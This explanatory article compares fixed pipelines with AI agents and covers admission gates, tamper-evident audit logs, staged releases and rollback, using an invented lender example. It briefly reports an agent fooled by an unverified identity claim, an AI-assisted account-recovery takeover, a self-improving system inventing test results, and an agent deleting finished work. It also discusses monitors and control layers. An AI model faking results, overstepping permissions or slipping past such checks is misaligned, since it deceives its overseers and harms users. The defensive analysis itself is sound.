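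Batches are only one source of variation. Verma kept the same serving program and changed only the component that computes attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another. The text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Such differences sometimes affect the answer too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests at temperature zero under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of up to 9% at a common 16-bit precision, but hardly varied at 32-bit precision.

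A fixed pipeline has the same weakness at any step that calls a model. The lender can know exactly which steps an application went through and still be unable to regenerate the sentence the model wrote at step four, so it has to store that sentence when the model writes it.

### What a fixed pipeline offers

The main advantage of a fixed pipeline is that a tester can list what it might do. If the lender's process has three yes-or-no branches, there are at most eight routes through it, and the tester can send an application down each one. An agent that makes ten calls, each to any of six tools, has about 60 million possible sequences of calls (6¹⁰).

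Testers can also check each branch's condition from both sides, for example with loans just below and just above the limit for automatic approval. A limit in code holds regardless of what an applicant writes. *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* (Mui) describes an early refund agent at the software company Salesforce. An engineer testing it typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. In the redesigned process, the refund step becomes available only after a verification function returns success. Salesforce sells this kind of software, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how well the product solves it.

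A tester can list every route through a fixed pipeline without knowing what it will output. If a model reads the tax return and its answer determines the branch, the tester knows all eight routes but still has to run test cases to measure how often the model picks the wrong one.

### Ten steps at 85%

A common argument for fixed pipelines is that errors accumulate. If a task takes ten independent steps and each succeeds 85% of the time, all ten succeed with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. For a 90% chance of finishing without an error, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

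The steps are rarely independent, so an exact calculation multiplies each step's success rate among the runs in which every earlier step succeeded. These rates can differ from the overall ones. Some applications, such as those with blurred scans, are hard at every step. Failures then cluster in the same runs, and more runs finish without any error than if the steps were independent.

Recovery changes the result even more. Suppose a check notices a failed step with probability d, and a single retry then works with probability r. A step that succeeds with probability p at the first attempt now succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × d × r. The table applies this to ten steps that each start at 85%:

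| Assumption | All ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, no recovery | 20% |
| Half the cases succeed at 95% per step, the other half at 75% | 33% |
| 15% of cases fail at every step, the rest at none | 85% |
| The check notices every failure, and a retry works 85% of the time | 80% |
| The check notices half the failures, and a retry works 85% of the time | 41% |
| The check notices every failure, but a retry works only 40% of the time | 39% |
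| Code that never fails replaces five of the ten steps | 44% |

The figure of 20% applies equally to an agent and to a pipeline that calls a model ten times in a fixed order. On its own, it supports using fewer model calls and better checks, but not fixing the order. A pipeline makes it easier to put a reliable check after every step, which raises d. An agent can try a different approach after a failure, which may raise r. Neither helps if the failed step has already done something irreversible.

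### What agents can do that pipelines cannot

A fixed pipeline can only take steps that someone wrote into it. Novoseltsev, Korablyov and colleagues, in *Agent-Orchestrated Architecture for Distributed AI Systems*, point out that such a pipeline usually has to wait for a person to change it when inputs are missing or a tool breaks. For example, a loan applicant who moved from abroad last year may have tax returns in another language, for a different tax year, with income in another currency. An agent could translate the returns, look up the exchange rate and ask for the missing months. The lender could write a branch for this case, but it can't write one for every unusual applicant.

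Those branches also cost money to maintain. Twelve yes-or-no facts about an applicant can combine in 4,096 ways, and a change in lending policy may affect any of them. Mui describes rule trees that failed as soon as a customer used wording the designers had not anticipated.

Diagnosis is the strongest case for an agent, because each finding determines what to look at next. A complete decision tree for network faults would require knowing all the faults in advance. According to a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly, variation between attempts can be worth paying for in exploratory work such as debugging, but is a defect in repeated transactions such as billing. A few wasted attempts hardly matter if $100 of computing finds a fault that would have cost a million dollars.

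This reasoning depends on two conditions that the commentary does not state: someone must be able to recognise the right answer, and failed attempts must do no damage. An agent that only reads logs meets the second condition, but one that restarts servers to see what happens may not.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, compared the two kinds of control directly. The task was to translate 382 test programs from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python. The models, prompts, tools and programs were the same in both conditions. In one, code fixed the order of the tools, the validation and the retries. In the other, the model decided all of this. Each figure below gives fixed control first and agent control second:

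| Model | Average share of tests passed | Runs that passed every test | Share of tests passed, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% / 96.4% | 90.2% / 91.8% | 95.9% / 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% / 96.4% | 91.0% / 93.7% | 96.2% / 95.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% / 95.8% | 87.2% / 90.6% | 95.1% / 94.1% |

Fixed control performed slightly better on average and in its worst runs, and it used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. For programs that read and write sequential files, a successful translation cost about $40 under fixed control and more than $140 under agent control. But with all three models, the agent produced more translations that passed every test.

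Lwin and Kumar conclude that fixed control does not reduce translation quality. That fits the average share of tests passed, but a translated payroll program that fails one test is not ready for use, and more of the agent's translations passed every test. A team that tests every translation and discards the failures benefits from this higher success rate, but the severity of the worst failures matters more if faulty translations might go into use.

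The differences in success are small, and the paper does not give the number of repeated runs, so some may be due to chance. The paper also does not explain why both sets of translations passed more tests than the original COBOL programs, and its counts for the separate modules do not add up to the printed totals. One of the two researchers also works at Astrio, the company that hosts the code.

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026), adding a control layer did not consistently make runs more repeatable. Dhage ran two small open models 100 times each on two invented tasks, calculating expected losses on twelve loans and classifying ten contract clauses. Repeatability was the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common one. The control layer fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step and checked the results. With it, repeatability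 rose from 42% to 55% in one of the four combinations of model and task, fell from 79% to 68% and from 56% to 38% in two others, and barely changed in the fourth.

The execution had not become less stable. The models wrote a plan before they started, and the measure counted "load_document" and "Load Document" as different. When the control layer also required the plan to follow a set format, repeatability rose to 98% in one combination and 100% in the other three. Part of this rise came from logging a standardised plan instead of the model's own words. Task success had been at least 97% from the start, leaving little room for improvement. The final version used about 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the free agent. One model became up to 25% faster and the other up to 47% slower.

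Two further comparisons found larger differences in success. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026), agents based on six models followed plain-text workflows and succeeded in 28% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. When the same workflows were compiled into a more program-like form, success rose to 72% to 88%, with 63% fewer input tokens and half as many output tokens. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave agents twelve tasks with either vague or detailed instructions. Detailed instructions raised the share of checkpoints passed at a similar cost, although several tasks did not improve. Because the agent controlled execution in both conditions, this experiment is better evidence about specifying the steps than about enforcing them.

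All four comparisons used tasks whose steps people could write down in advance, which favours fixed control. Even so, the agent had the higher success rate in the COBOL experiment. None of the comparisons tested open-ended diagnosis, where an agent should have its greatest advantage.

### A model proposes and code authorises

The two kinds of control can share one action path. Another article from O'Reilly describes an insurance agent that reads a request to cover a property worth £15 million and proposes a quote, but has no credentials to issue it. Code checks the proposal against a file of limits, finds that the property exceeds the agent's £10 million limit, and sends the case to a senior underwriter, who no longer has to review every £2 million request. The agent can't read or edit the file, and the limits change only when people release a new version. Under this design, a self-modifying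 agent could rewrite its instructions without gaining any authority.

The check is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. In the article's sample code, the property value comes from the agent's own proposal. If the agent misread £15 million as £1.5 million, the proposal would pass. The code should take the value from the application form or another source that the agent cannot alter.

A proposal can also respect every limit and still be wrong. In an example from the O'Reilly commentary, a customer asks to cancel a subscription, and an agent whose goal is to retain customers proposes a 15% discount. The format is valid and the discount is within the limit. The commentary suggests a simple, separate classifier that detects cancellation requests and blocks conflicting proposals. This would work here only because someone had foreseen that conflict. The design also delays each decision, and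 badly chosen limits either send staff too many exceptions or hide cases they should see.

### A model writes the workflow once

A model can also write a program that handles every case without the model. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) points out that people can read, test and correct such a program, so a mistake becomes an ordinary programming error. *Compiled AI* (2026) reports that such programs completed 96% of a set of structured tasks with no model calls at run time. Writing the program used about as many tokens as having the model handle 17 transactions directly, so over 1,000 transactions the direct approach would use 57 times as many tokens.

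This moves the model from the action path to the change path, because each new program is a candidate change that has to pass the admission gate. A weak gate is especially dangerous here because a faulty program makes the same mistake for every applicant it affects until someone notices, while a model that handles applications one at a time may make different mistakes on different days. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a production platform that checked whether model-written workflows had a valid structure and displayed properly, but did not yet block those with the wrong meaning, so the income threshold in the wrong unit would have passed.

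### A fixed planner with replaceable parts

In the design by Novoseltsev and colleagues, a fixed plan calls components that the operator can replace. Their example is melanoma screening. One component asks the patient questions, and another estimates the risk from a photograph. The plan compares this estimate with two thresholds, then reassures the patient, requests more answers or a clearer photograph, or recommends an in-person examination.

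Each component has a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs and error codes, so a new image model can replace the old one without changing the plan. At most one next step is open at any time, retries have a cap, and a case with no permitted step left goes to a safe stop. These rules guarantee that the process ends in a defined way, but not that the new model is as accurate as the old one. Two models can satisfy the same contract and give the same patient different risk scores, so a replacement component needs the same regression test as an edited instruction.

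### A simple controller that takes over

Physical systems often cannot wait for a person to authorise each action. The computer scientist Lui Sha's *Simplex* architecture addresses this by pairing a high-performance controller with a high-assurance one and switching between them based on a monitored condition, as summarised in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). The high-performance controller is complex and runs most of the time, but it does not have to be fully verified. Engineers verify the simpler high-assurance controller, the monitor and the switch.

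The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough for it to recover. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 150 metres and is descending at 10 metres per second under a complex autopilot. The aircraft can lose up to 60 metres while the simple controller levels it out, and another 10 metres between the monitor's once-a-second height checks. The monitor must therefore switch at 220 metres or above. In aviation, this approach is called *run-time assurance* because it relies on monitoring the complex function in flight instead of proving beforehand that it always behaves well.

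The approach suits self-modification well, since the complex controller can change as often as needed while the verified part stays the same. But it is demanding, because it needs a simple behaviour that is safe from every state in which the switch might happen, and a monitor that the changing component cannot access. The safe behaviour must also leave the system useful, which is easy to overlook when a test counts only violations. A cruder safety filter that Qin and colleagues built for a simulated robot removed nearly all violations on most tasks, but left the robot unable to complete any.

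### A drug dose, a payment and an outage

Suppose a hospital agent notices that a patient's kidneys are clearing a drug more slowly and proposes a lower dose. The action path should be fixed, because the steps for changing a dose are known, an error can be fatal, and nobody can take back a dose once it is given. The agent may search the notes and explain its proposal, but code should take the weight and laboratory values directly from the patient's record, compute the permitted range and require a doctor's approval. If the agent supplied the weight itself and gave 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, a weight-based dose would be 2.2 times too high, and a format check would not catch the error.

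A dose change lacks the simple safe fallback that Simplex needs. If the code rejects the proposal and leaves the old dose in place, the drug continues to build up. The pipeline has to alert a doctor and call someone else if the first does not respond in time. Edits to the permitted range belong on the change path, and the agent should have no part in approving them.

Releasing a payment also follows known steps, and the money may be impossible to recover. An agent can read the invoice, match it to an order and write to the supplier about a discrepancy, but code should check the amount, the approver and the receiving account. The account number must come from the supplier's existing record, because a forged invoice will contain the forger's account number. The O'Reilly commentary describes the same mistake at Meta, where attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted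 recovery process. The process sent password-reset links to addresses the attackers supplied, without checking that those addresses belonged to the accounts.

If the connection fails after the bank has received a payment order, retrying can pay the supplier twice. A retry is safe only if each order carries a unique number and the bank ignores repeated numbers. An agent's ability to improvise is a liability here, because a new order created after a failure would have a different number and bypass this protection.

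A novel network outage is different because nobody knows the steps in advance, and reading logs does no harm. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system at Microsoft's Azure Networking group in which agents investigate new incidents freely but pause for approval before they change anything. Repairs that keep working become code in two stages:

1. After at least ten successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs and no safety violations, the steps become fixed. A model still interprets some of the information.
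2. After at least fifty successful runs in that form, with at least 99% consistency in the model's classifications, rules replace the model. The code must pass its regression tests, and a person reviews it.

After eight months, fully fixed workflows handled about 45% of runs, partly fixed ones 30% and agents 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik, the only author, had no control group, so other improvements may account for some of the saving. The thresholds are also less strict than they sound. After ten successes without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 26%, and after fifty, that it is below about 6%.

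One of the fixed workflows broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system automatically returned it to the partly fixed form, in which a model could read the new format, and later made it fully fixed again. This is the reverse of Simplex, because the less predictable component took over when the simple one failed. This is reasonable for a network repair in which the model only interprets text and code still restricts every action, although a misread output could trigger the wrong permitted action. In a drug pump, the same automatic handover would have a model interpret the readings just when they had stopped making sense.

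## What the audit record of a change must contain

When fixed code approves or rejects changes, it can also record each decision. In Akhtyamov's design, the gate must write its entry before a change can go live, so no change passes through it unrecorded. If people write the entries afterwards, the record depends on their memory and willingness to record what happened.

A complete entry has ten fields. The right-hand column shows their values for the lender's switch from payslips to tax returns. The whole example is invented, including the digests.

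| Field | Question it answers | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Versions before and after | Which instructions were in force? | Version 14 (digest 5e1c…) to version 15 (digest b07a…) |
| Exact difference | What changed? | Out: "Turn down applicants who cannot supply three recent payslips." In: "If an applicant has no payslips, accept two years of tax returns instead." |
| Triggering cases | Why did anyone want a change? | 31 complaints from self-employed applicants in February, by case number |
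| Proposer | Who or what wrote it? | The screening agent, version 14, and the name of the model release it ran on |
| Test data and result | What did it repair and what did it break? | Complaint file: 28 of 31 corrected. Protected file: 0 of 400 broken. Digests of both files |
| Gate version | By which rule did it pass? | Gate 6, which tolerates regressions on 1% of protected cases |
| Approver | Who answers for it? | The head of credit policy, by name |
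| Time | When did it take effect? | Approved 3 March 2026, 13:10 UTC; live from 15:00 UTC |
| Deployment scope | Whose applications does it affect? | New small-loan applications; open cases stay on version 14 |
| Rollback target | What comes back if it fails? | Version 14, in storage; restoring it takes less than an hour |

The record needs a digest of a file's text as well as its version number, because somebody can edit the file and leave its name unchanged. The digest would then no longer match. The test files need digests for the same reason. The lender relabels its stored cases whenever lending policy changes, and a later auditor has to know which answers the gate used in March.

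The audit record must include the gate's version because the same result can pass one version and fail another. In Akhtyamov's simulation, changing the tolerance changed whether the correct repair passed.

The triggering cases contain personal data that the lender may later have to delete, but deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log looks like tampering. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that authorises agents' tool calls from outside the machine the agents run on. After the retention period, the service erases the encrypted contents of an entry, keeps their digest and logs the erasure as a new entry. Auditors can still verify the log, although nobody can read the erased contents. A plain digest gives little protection to a short field such as a date of birth, because a program can try all 36,500 dates in a century. The lender should add a long random number to the data before computing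 the digest, and delete that number together with the data.

### Rejected candidates

Candidate A, which would have stopped the agent from turning anyone down for missing payslips, also needs an entry. The entry has the same fields through the gate version, then gives the reason for rejection, which is that the candidate broke 22 of the 400 protected cases when the limit was four.

An auditor needs a record of the rejected changes to judge an accepted one. Some useless candidates pass by luck, so passing on the second attempt is stronger evidence that a change works than passing after two hundred attempts on the same cases. An auditor can't distinguish these two situations if the log contains only accepted changes.

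Logged rejections can also reveal a faulty gate. When Akhtyamov's gate used outdated answers, it rejected every candidate, including the correct repair. A log of only acceptances would have been empty, just as it would have been if the screen had needed no repair.

Logging rejected candidates also lets reviewers see what the agent keeps trying to do. If the lender's agent proposes a looser income check every week in different words, a reviewer can investigate before one version is accepted. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since Akhtyamov's 540 simulated logs held about 81 entries each (43,814 in total), counting both accepted and rejected candidates.

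### Predictions written before the result

The record should also include a prediction about the change, like the one that *Agentic Harness Engineering* (April 2026) attaches to every edit. The system stores each prediction in a *change manifest*, which also lists the files changed and explains why it edited, for example, a tool instead of the prompt. It also commits each edit separately in the version-control program Git, so people can inspect or undo it on its own.

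In one programming task, the agent correctly rendered the required image file, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up, even though the prompt advised against destroying finished work. For round 5, the system added a new rule to the prompt and a guard in the command-line tool to block the deletion of verified files. The manifest entries for both edits predicted the same four repairs. Three of those tasks recovered, including the image task, and the fourth partly recovered.

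The manifest records why the system made both edits, but the result cannot show how much each contributed, because they went live together and had the same predicted effect. A lender that wants to measure the effect of a single edit has to test it alone. In the image task, by contrast, the logs show the guard intercepting the deletion.

The experiment compared predictions with results over nine rounds on 89 tasks. Precision is the share of predicted events that happened, and recall is the share of actual events that the agent had predicted.

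| What the agent predicted | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would repair | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted repairs about five times as well as chance and regressions about twice as well as chance, but it missed eight of every nine regressions. Some of those were probably unpredictable, because the system attempted each task only twice per round. An agent that passes a task half the time has a 31% chance of doing worse on it in the next round even if nothing changes. The figures also come from a single run of the whole procedure.

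The agent's list of tasks at risk is too unreliable for choosing which protected cases to replay, so the gate should replay all of them. In the experiment, the system compared an edit's effects with the prediction only after the edit had been in force for a whole round. A wrong prediction on a benchmark wastes some computing, but a lender should make this comparison on stored applications before applying the edit to real ones.

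### A hash chain with three entries

An entry is of little use if someone can rewrite it undetected after a complaint. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable by including in each entry a digest of the previous entry. In aiAuthZ, an entry's digest covers its sequence number, its contents and the previous entry's digest.

Real systems compute digests with a function such as SHA-256, which gives a completely different result if a single letter changes. A simpler function can illustrate the idea. Suppose each entry's contents are reduced to a number, and the system computes the entry's digest by multiplying the previous digest by seven, adding that number, and keeping only the last two digits.

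| Entry | Contents | As a number | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate A rejected | 31 | 00 | 31 |
| 2 | Candidate B accepted as version 15 | 52 | 31 | 69 |
| 3 | Version 16 accepted | 84 | 69 | 67 |

To verify the log, a program starts at the top and recomputes every digest.

- **Altered entry.** Someone edits entry 2 so that its number becomes 53. The program gets 70 (7 × 31 + 53 = 270), but the entry contains 69. If the forger changes that to 70 as well, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still gives 69 as the previous digest.
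- **Removed entry.** Without entry 2, entry 3 directly follows entry 1. It gives 69 as the previous digest, but entry 1 has 31. The sequence numbers also jump from 1 to 3.
- **Reordered entries.** If entries 2 and 3 change places, entry 3 again follows entry 1 and the same mismatch appears.

A forger can also recompute the digests after the edit. With 53 in entry 2, the digests become 31, 70 and 74, and the log passes verification. Only someone who recorded the original digest, 67, can tell that the log was changed. aiAuthZ therefore gives operators the newest digest to store somewhere nobody can overwrite it.

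All 540 of Akhtyamov's logs passed verification. Nobody had tampered with them, so this result shows that the program writes consistent logs but does not test how well the chain detects forgery.

### What an intact chain leaves open

An intact chain shows that entries have not been changed since they were recorded, but they may have been false from the start. It would have preserved the Darwin Gödel Machine's invented test results, for example. The program that runs the tests should therefore write the result and sign it with a key that the agent cannot use. A signature identifies who vouched for an entry, which is useful in a dispute, but the signer can still be wrong, so the record should also include the test files and raw outputs that an auditor needs to repeat the test.

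The chain also does not show that every event reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, states that it does not try to guarantee completeness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures and chains cannot guarantee it. If the audited party never submits an entry for a forbidden action, the log is the same as if the action had never happened, and every entry still verifies.

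The same paper cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's records. A hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. The sample is small, and an outside log records only what passes through it, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. The lender already has outside logs. Its mail system counts refusal letters, and its file store records every write to the instruction file. If the mail system sent 212 refusals in a day and the agent's log contains only 209, someone should investigate the three that are missing from the log.

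Catching a violation is easier than ruling one out, because an auditor can show that the agent exceeded its permissions with one authenticated action and a complete list of permissions that does not allow it. To support the claim that the agent stayed within its permissions, the auditor needs independent records that would have shown any violation.

The newest entries are the easiest to delete unnoticed. If someone deletes entry 3 from the toy log, entries 1 and 2 still verify, because no later entry refers to entry 3. Signing the entries is not enough to prevent this. *EmLog* (2017) summarises an older method in which the logging program regularly replaces its secret key, so that someone who steals today's key cannot forge last week's entries. But *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out that the thief can still delete entries from the end of the log.

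One way to detect that the last entries have been deleted is to keep a combined signature over all entries so far, which won't match a shortened log. The program has to discard earlier combined signatures, or a forger could shorten the log and restore the old signature that matches it. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) warns of this weakness in systems that store readable entries next to the unencrypted codes, or tags, that authenticate them.

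A simpler method is to send the newest digest to someone outside the lender. If the external auditor receives it every night, a forger can remove undetected only the entries written since the last transmission. *Accountability of Things* (2023) adds receipts, which people and devices request for each logged interaction with a system. The head of credit policy could keep a signed receipt for every approval, which would contradict the log if the entry were missing.

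The outsider has to be independent of the operator. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log that the operator runs within its own systems may reveal tampering but still requires trust in the operator. The alternatives it lists include trusted timestamping services, which certify that a digest existed at a given time, and public logs that anyone can check. The lender can use either without revealing any applicant's data, since it shares only the digest. Neither can fill in anything missing from the lender's log.

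### The edit to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

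A person made this change, not the AI system. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) attributes it to an employee, citing xAI's post. Grok also blamed a rogue employee when users asked, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is not evidence of who edited them.

xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

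xAI's public statement covers few of the ten fields. It gives the time and the product affected, but not the old or new wording, who made the edit, or how it got past review. The time is also ambiguous because xAI gave it in "PST", although California is on daylight time in May. The change may therefore have happened an hour later by local clocks than the statement suggests. The lender's entry uses UTC to avoid this ambiguity. xAI may have recorded much more internally.

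Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recounts a similar, earlier case. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

xAI published Grok's prompts, but the public record was incomplete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic content. xAI traced this to a code update on 7 July and, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), later removed deprecated code. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the instructions that xAI blamed with the public history of its prompts. The history was missing a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. xAI was updating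 the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically with each deployment.

GitHub stores files with Git, which links each commit to its predecessor by a digest, so the published history was a hash chain. The chain could be intact and still lack a line that had reached users.

A gate cannot log an edit that bypasses it, so something has to check what is running. The program that loads the lender's instructions can compute their digest each time and refuse any text whose digest has no approved entry in the log. If an employee edited the file directly, the edit would then stop the agent or trigger an alarm. The program needs to check everything that goes into the prompt, including text that other code inserts, and the employee must not be able to change the program alone.

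### Explaining a change and repeating a decision

Suppose a lender refuses an application in April and the applicant asks for the reasons in September. With a good record, the lender can reconstruct which instructions were in force, who approved them and on what evidence. The record may not show whether the system would refuse the same application again today. Akhtyamov distinguishes these two questions after a reviewer pointed out that an earlier version had confused them, and claims only that the log makes the change auditable.

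The distinction matters most when the lender uses a model hosted by a supplier, because the supplier's updates leave no trace in the lender's log. The agent may read tax returns differently from one day to the next, even though the digest of version 15 still matches and the chain still verifies. Akhtyamov recommends three precautions for hosted models.

The lender should *pin* the model by requesting a specific release instead of a general name that the supplier redirects to its latest one. It must also record settings such as temperature. With a hosted model, the lender never receives the weights, so it cannot compute their digest and has to rely on the supplier's promise that the release is unchanged. The supplier may also retire the release, and then nobody outside the supplier can rerun the April decision.

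Stored tool responses deal with another source of change, the outside data that the agent looks up. The credit register may have listed an unpaid debt in April that the applicant has since settled. If the lender stored the register's response, it can give the agent the same response in September. This works only while the agent makes the same calls, because there is no stored response if a newer version sends the register a query that the old one never sent.

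Such records also help find faults. Ge and colleagues report that users of Anthropic's research system complained that it missed easily available information. Its developers could not tell whether the searches, the choice of sources or the tools were at fault until they began tracing the steps of live runs.

*Probe prompts* are a fixed set of test inputs that the lender sends to the model on a schedule, for example a hundred invented applications every night. If the answers shift while the harness stays the same, the model or something around it has probably changed. Hosted models can give different answers to the same input, so the lender first has to measure how much the answers vary on ordinary nights. A small set can miss small changes. If an update alters 1% of decisions, a hundred probes contain no affected case 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With three hundred probes, this falls to 5%.

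When the probes show a shift, or the supplier announces one, the lender should write an entry even though its own files are unchanged. The entry names the old and new model releases as far as the lender knows them, includes the probe results, and marks the test result for version 15 as out of date until the gate has run again.

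## Releasing a change in stages and undoing it

Version 15 of the lender's instructions passed the gate, but the gate tested it only on stored applications, so nobody yet knows how it will treat new applicants. A staged release introduces the change gradually, so that a fault the gate missed affects few applicants before someone restores the old version.

### From stored cases to real ones

*Replay* runs the new version on stored cases, as the admission gate already does. It finds familiar cases that the new version gets wrong, but if the new version asks a question that the old one didn't, the stored case contains no answer. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each logged event as exactly replayable, approximately replayable or not replayable. Testers would then know how much of a replay is guesswork.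 The paper argues for this design but does not test it.

In *shadow running*, the new version processes live applications alongside the old one, but only the old version's decisions take effect. This can reveal faults that depend on current inputs or live systems. For example, the tax office may have introduced a form last month that no stored case includes, or the credit register may respond too slowly to the extra queries version 15 makes. The shadow copy must not have tools that send letters or move money, or applicants may get two answers. Because applicants never see the shadow copy's requests, shadow running cannot show how they would respond to them.

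A *limited release*, often called a canary release, lets the new version decide a small share of real cases. The lender might now discover that many self-employed applicants misunderstand the request for tax returns and give up. The lender should assign each applicant to one version for the whole application, so that nobody has to satisfy two sets of rules. In a hospital, a doctor should still check every dose, because an error could harm a patient even if the new version handles only the first 5% of cases.

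*Full release* exposes faults that are too rare to show up in a small share of applications. Suppose the lender receives 500 applications a day and version 15 mishandles one in 200. As with protected cases, the lender needs about 600 applications for a 95% chance that at least one is mishandled. A 5% release takes 24 days to reach that number, while a full release takes little more than a day. Other faults appear only when the new version is widely used. For example, fraudsters may exploit a rule only once it applies to most applicants. Unpaid loans may take a year to appear, so the lender may want to keep a small group on the old version for comparison, if the old rules are still acceptable.

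*Rollback* restores an earlier version. It is mainly a repair, but it also helps locate the cause of a problem. If errors stop after a rollback from version 15 to version 14, version 15 probably caused them. If they continue, the cause may be something else, such as an update to the supplier's model.

### LinkedIn's weekly cycle

A customer-support agent at LinkedIn uses several of these stages in production. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system revises its own prompts and the settings it uses to search help articles. The underlying model and the collection of articles stay fixed within each round. The optimisation loop usually runs weekly, but a content update or a detected regression can also start it. One cycle takes hours to days.

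A language model first writes a set of candidate prompts. The system scores them on test conversations, keeps the best, and produces the next set by blending pairs of them and making small alterations. The search does not change the business rules, and a prompt that violates one either gets a score of zero or is excluded before scoring.

Candidates reach customers only after offline regression checks and a staged rollout, and the system can return to the previous version if its safeguards fail. LinkedIn first tries new ways of running the agent on new services with little traffic, then extends them to established ones. Each article update creates a new snapshot and moves a pointer to it, keeping the old content. Rebuilding one faulty search index would have taken hours, but redirecting queries to a safe pool of articles cut recovery to minutes.

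LinkedIn compared the complete system with its previous agent, which had a handwritten prompt and a fixed search procedure, in a two-week experiment that randomly assigned users to one or the other:

| Measure | Previous agent | Self-evolving system | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% | +9.0 points (8.4 to 9.6) |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% | +4.8 points (3.8 to 5.7) |
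| Cases sent to the correct team | 38.2% | 68.8% | +30.6 points (23.6 to 37.6) |

The first two results are based on tens of thousands of conversations per group, and the third is based on 356 labelled decisions per group. Wang and colleagues also monitored customer satisfaction, response time and moderation incidents, none of which worsened.

The gains are large, but it's hard to say how much of them came from self-modification, because the new system also let the agent decide when to search and the experiment did not separate this from the evolving prompts. In a separate test of the prompt search on 30 cases, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, or two more correct answers. There are also no figures on how many bad changes the regression checks stopped or how often LinkedIn had to roll one back. The experiment is good evidence that a company can run such a cycle at scale,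 but much weaker evidence about how well the release stages protect users.

### Restoring a version and reversing its effects

Rollback changes what the agent will do next. It does not change what the agent has already done.

| What the faulty version did | What remains after rollback | What someone still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a sound application | The refusal, and perhaps a more expensive loan from elsewhere | Find the applicant, reconsider and explain |
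| Paid the wrong account | The payment | Ask for the money back, possibly in court |
| Deleted a customer's record | The gap, and any decisions made without the record | Restore a backup and review those decisions |
| Gave too high a dose | The drug in the patient's body | Treat the patient |

The work in the last column is *compensation*, a new action that reduces the harm without restoring the original state. To start, the lender needs a list of every case the faulty version handled, which is one reason to store the version's name with each decision. The lender also needs to review the notes the agent saved while the faulty version was running, because version 14 may read them.

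It helps to estimate in advance how much harm can accumulate before a rollback. A rough figure is the number of actions per day multiplied by the share that goes to the new version, its error rate, and the number of days until someone restores the old version. With 500 applications a day, a 5% release, a 2% error rate and ten days before rollback, five applicants would get a wrong decision, compared with 100 under a full release.

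The lender can also make some actions reversible for a while. It can hold payments until the next morning, or hide a deleted record for thirty days before erasing it. A drug infusion can't be delayed like this, so the protection has to come before it starts.

### When a change counts as recoverable

Undoing a change can be harder than it looks, even inside the system. Suppose an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60 and stores "set it back to 30" as the undo instruction. If another installation had a limit of 45 seconds before the same change, following that instruction would set its limit to 30, a value nobody had chosen for that installation.

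*EvoUndo*, published in August 2026, turns this into a condition that a program can test. Let s be the state of the harness before a change m. A capture step w first saves whatever the change will overwrite, including whether it existed at all. The change then produces the new state m(s) and a receipt r for anything it opened, such as a network connection. An undo step u uses all of this to produce

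ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), r).

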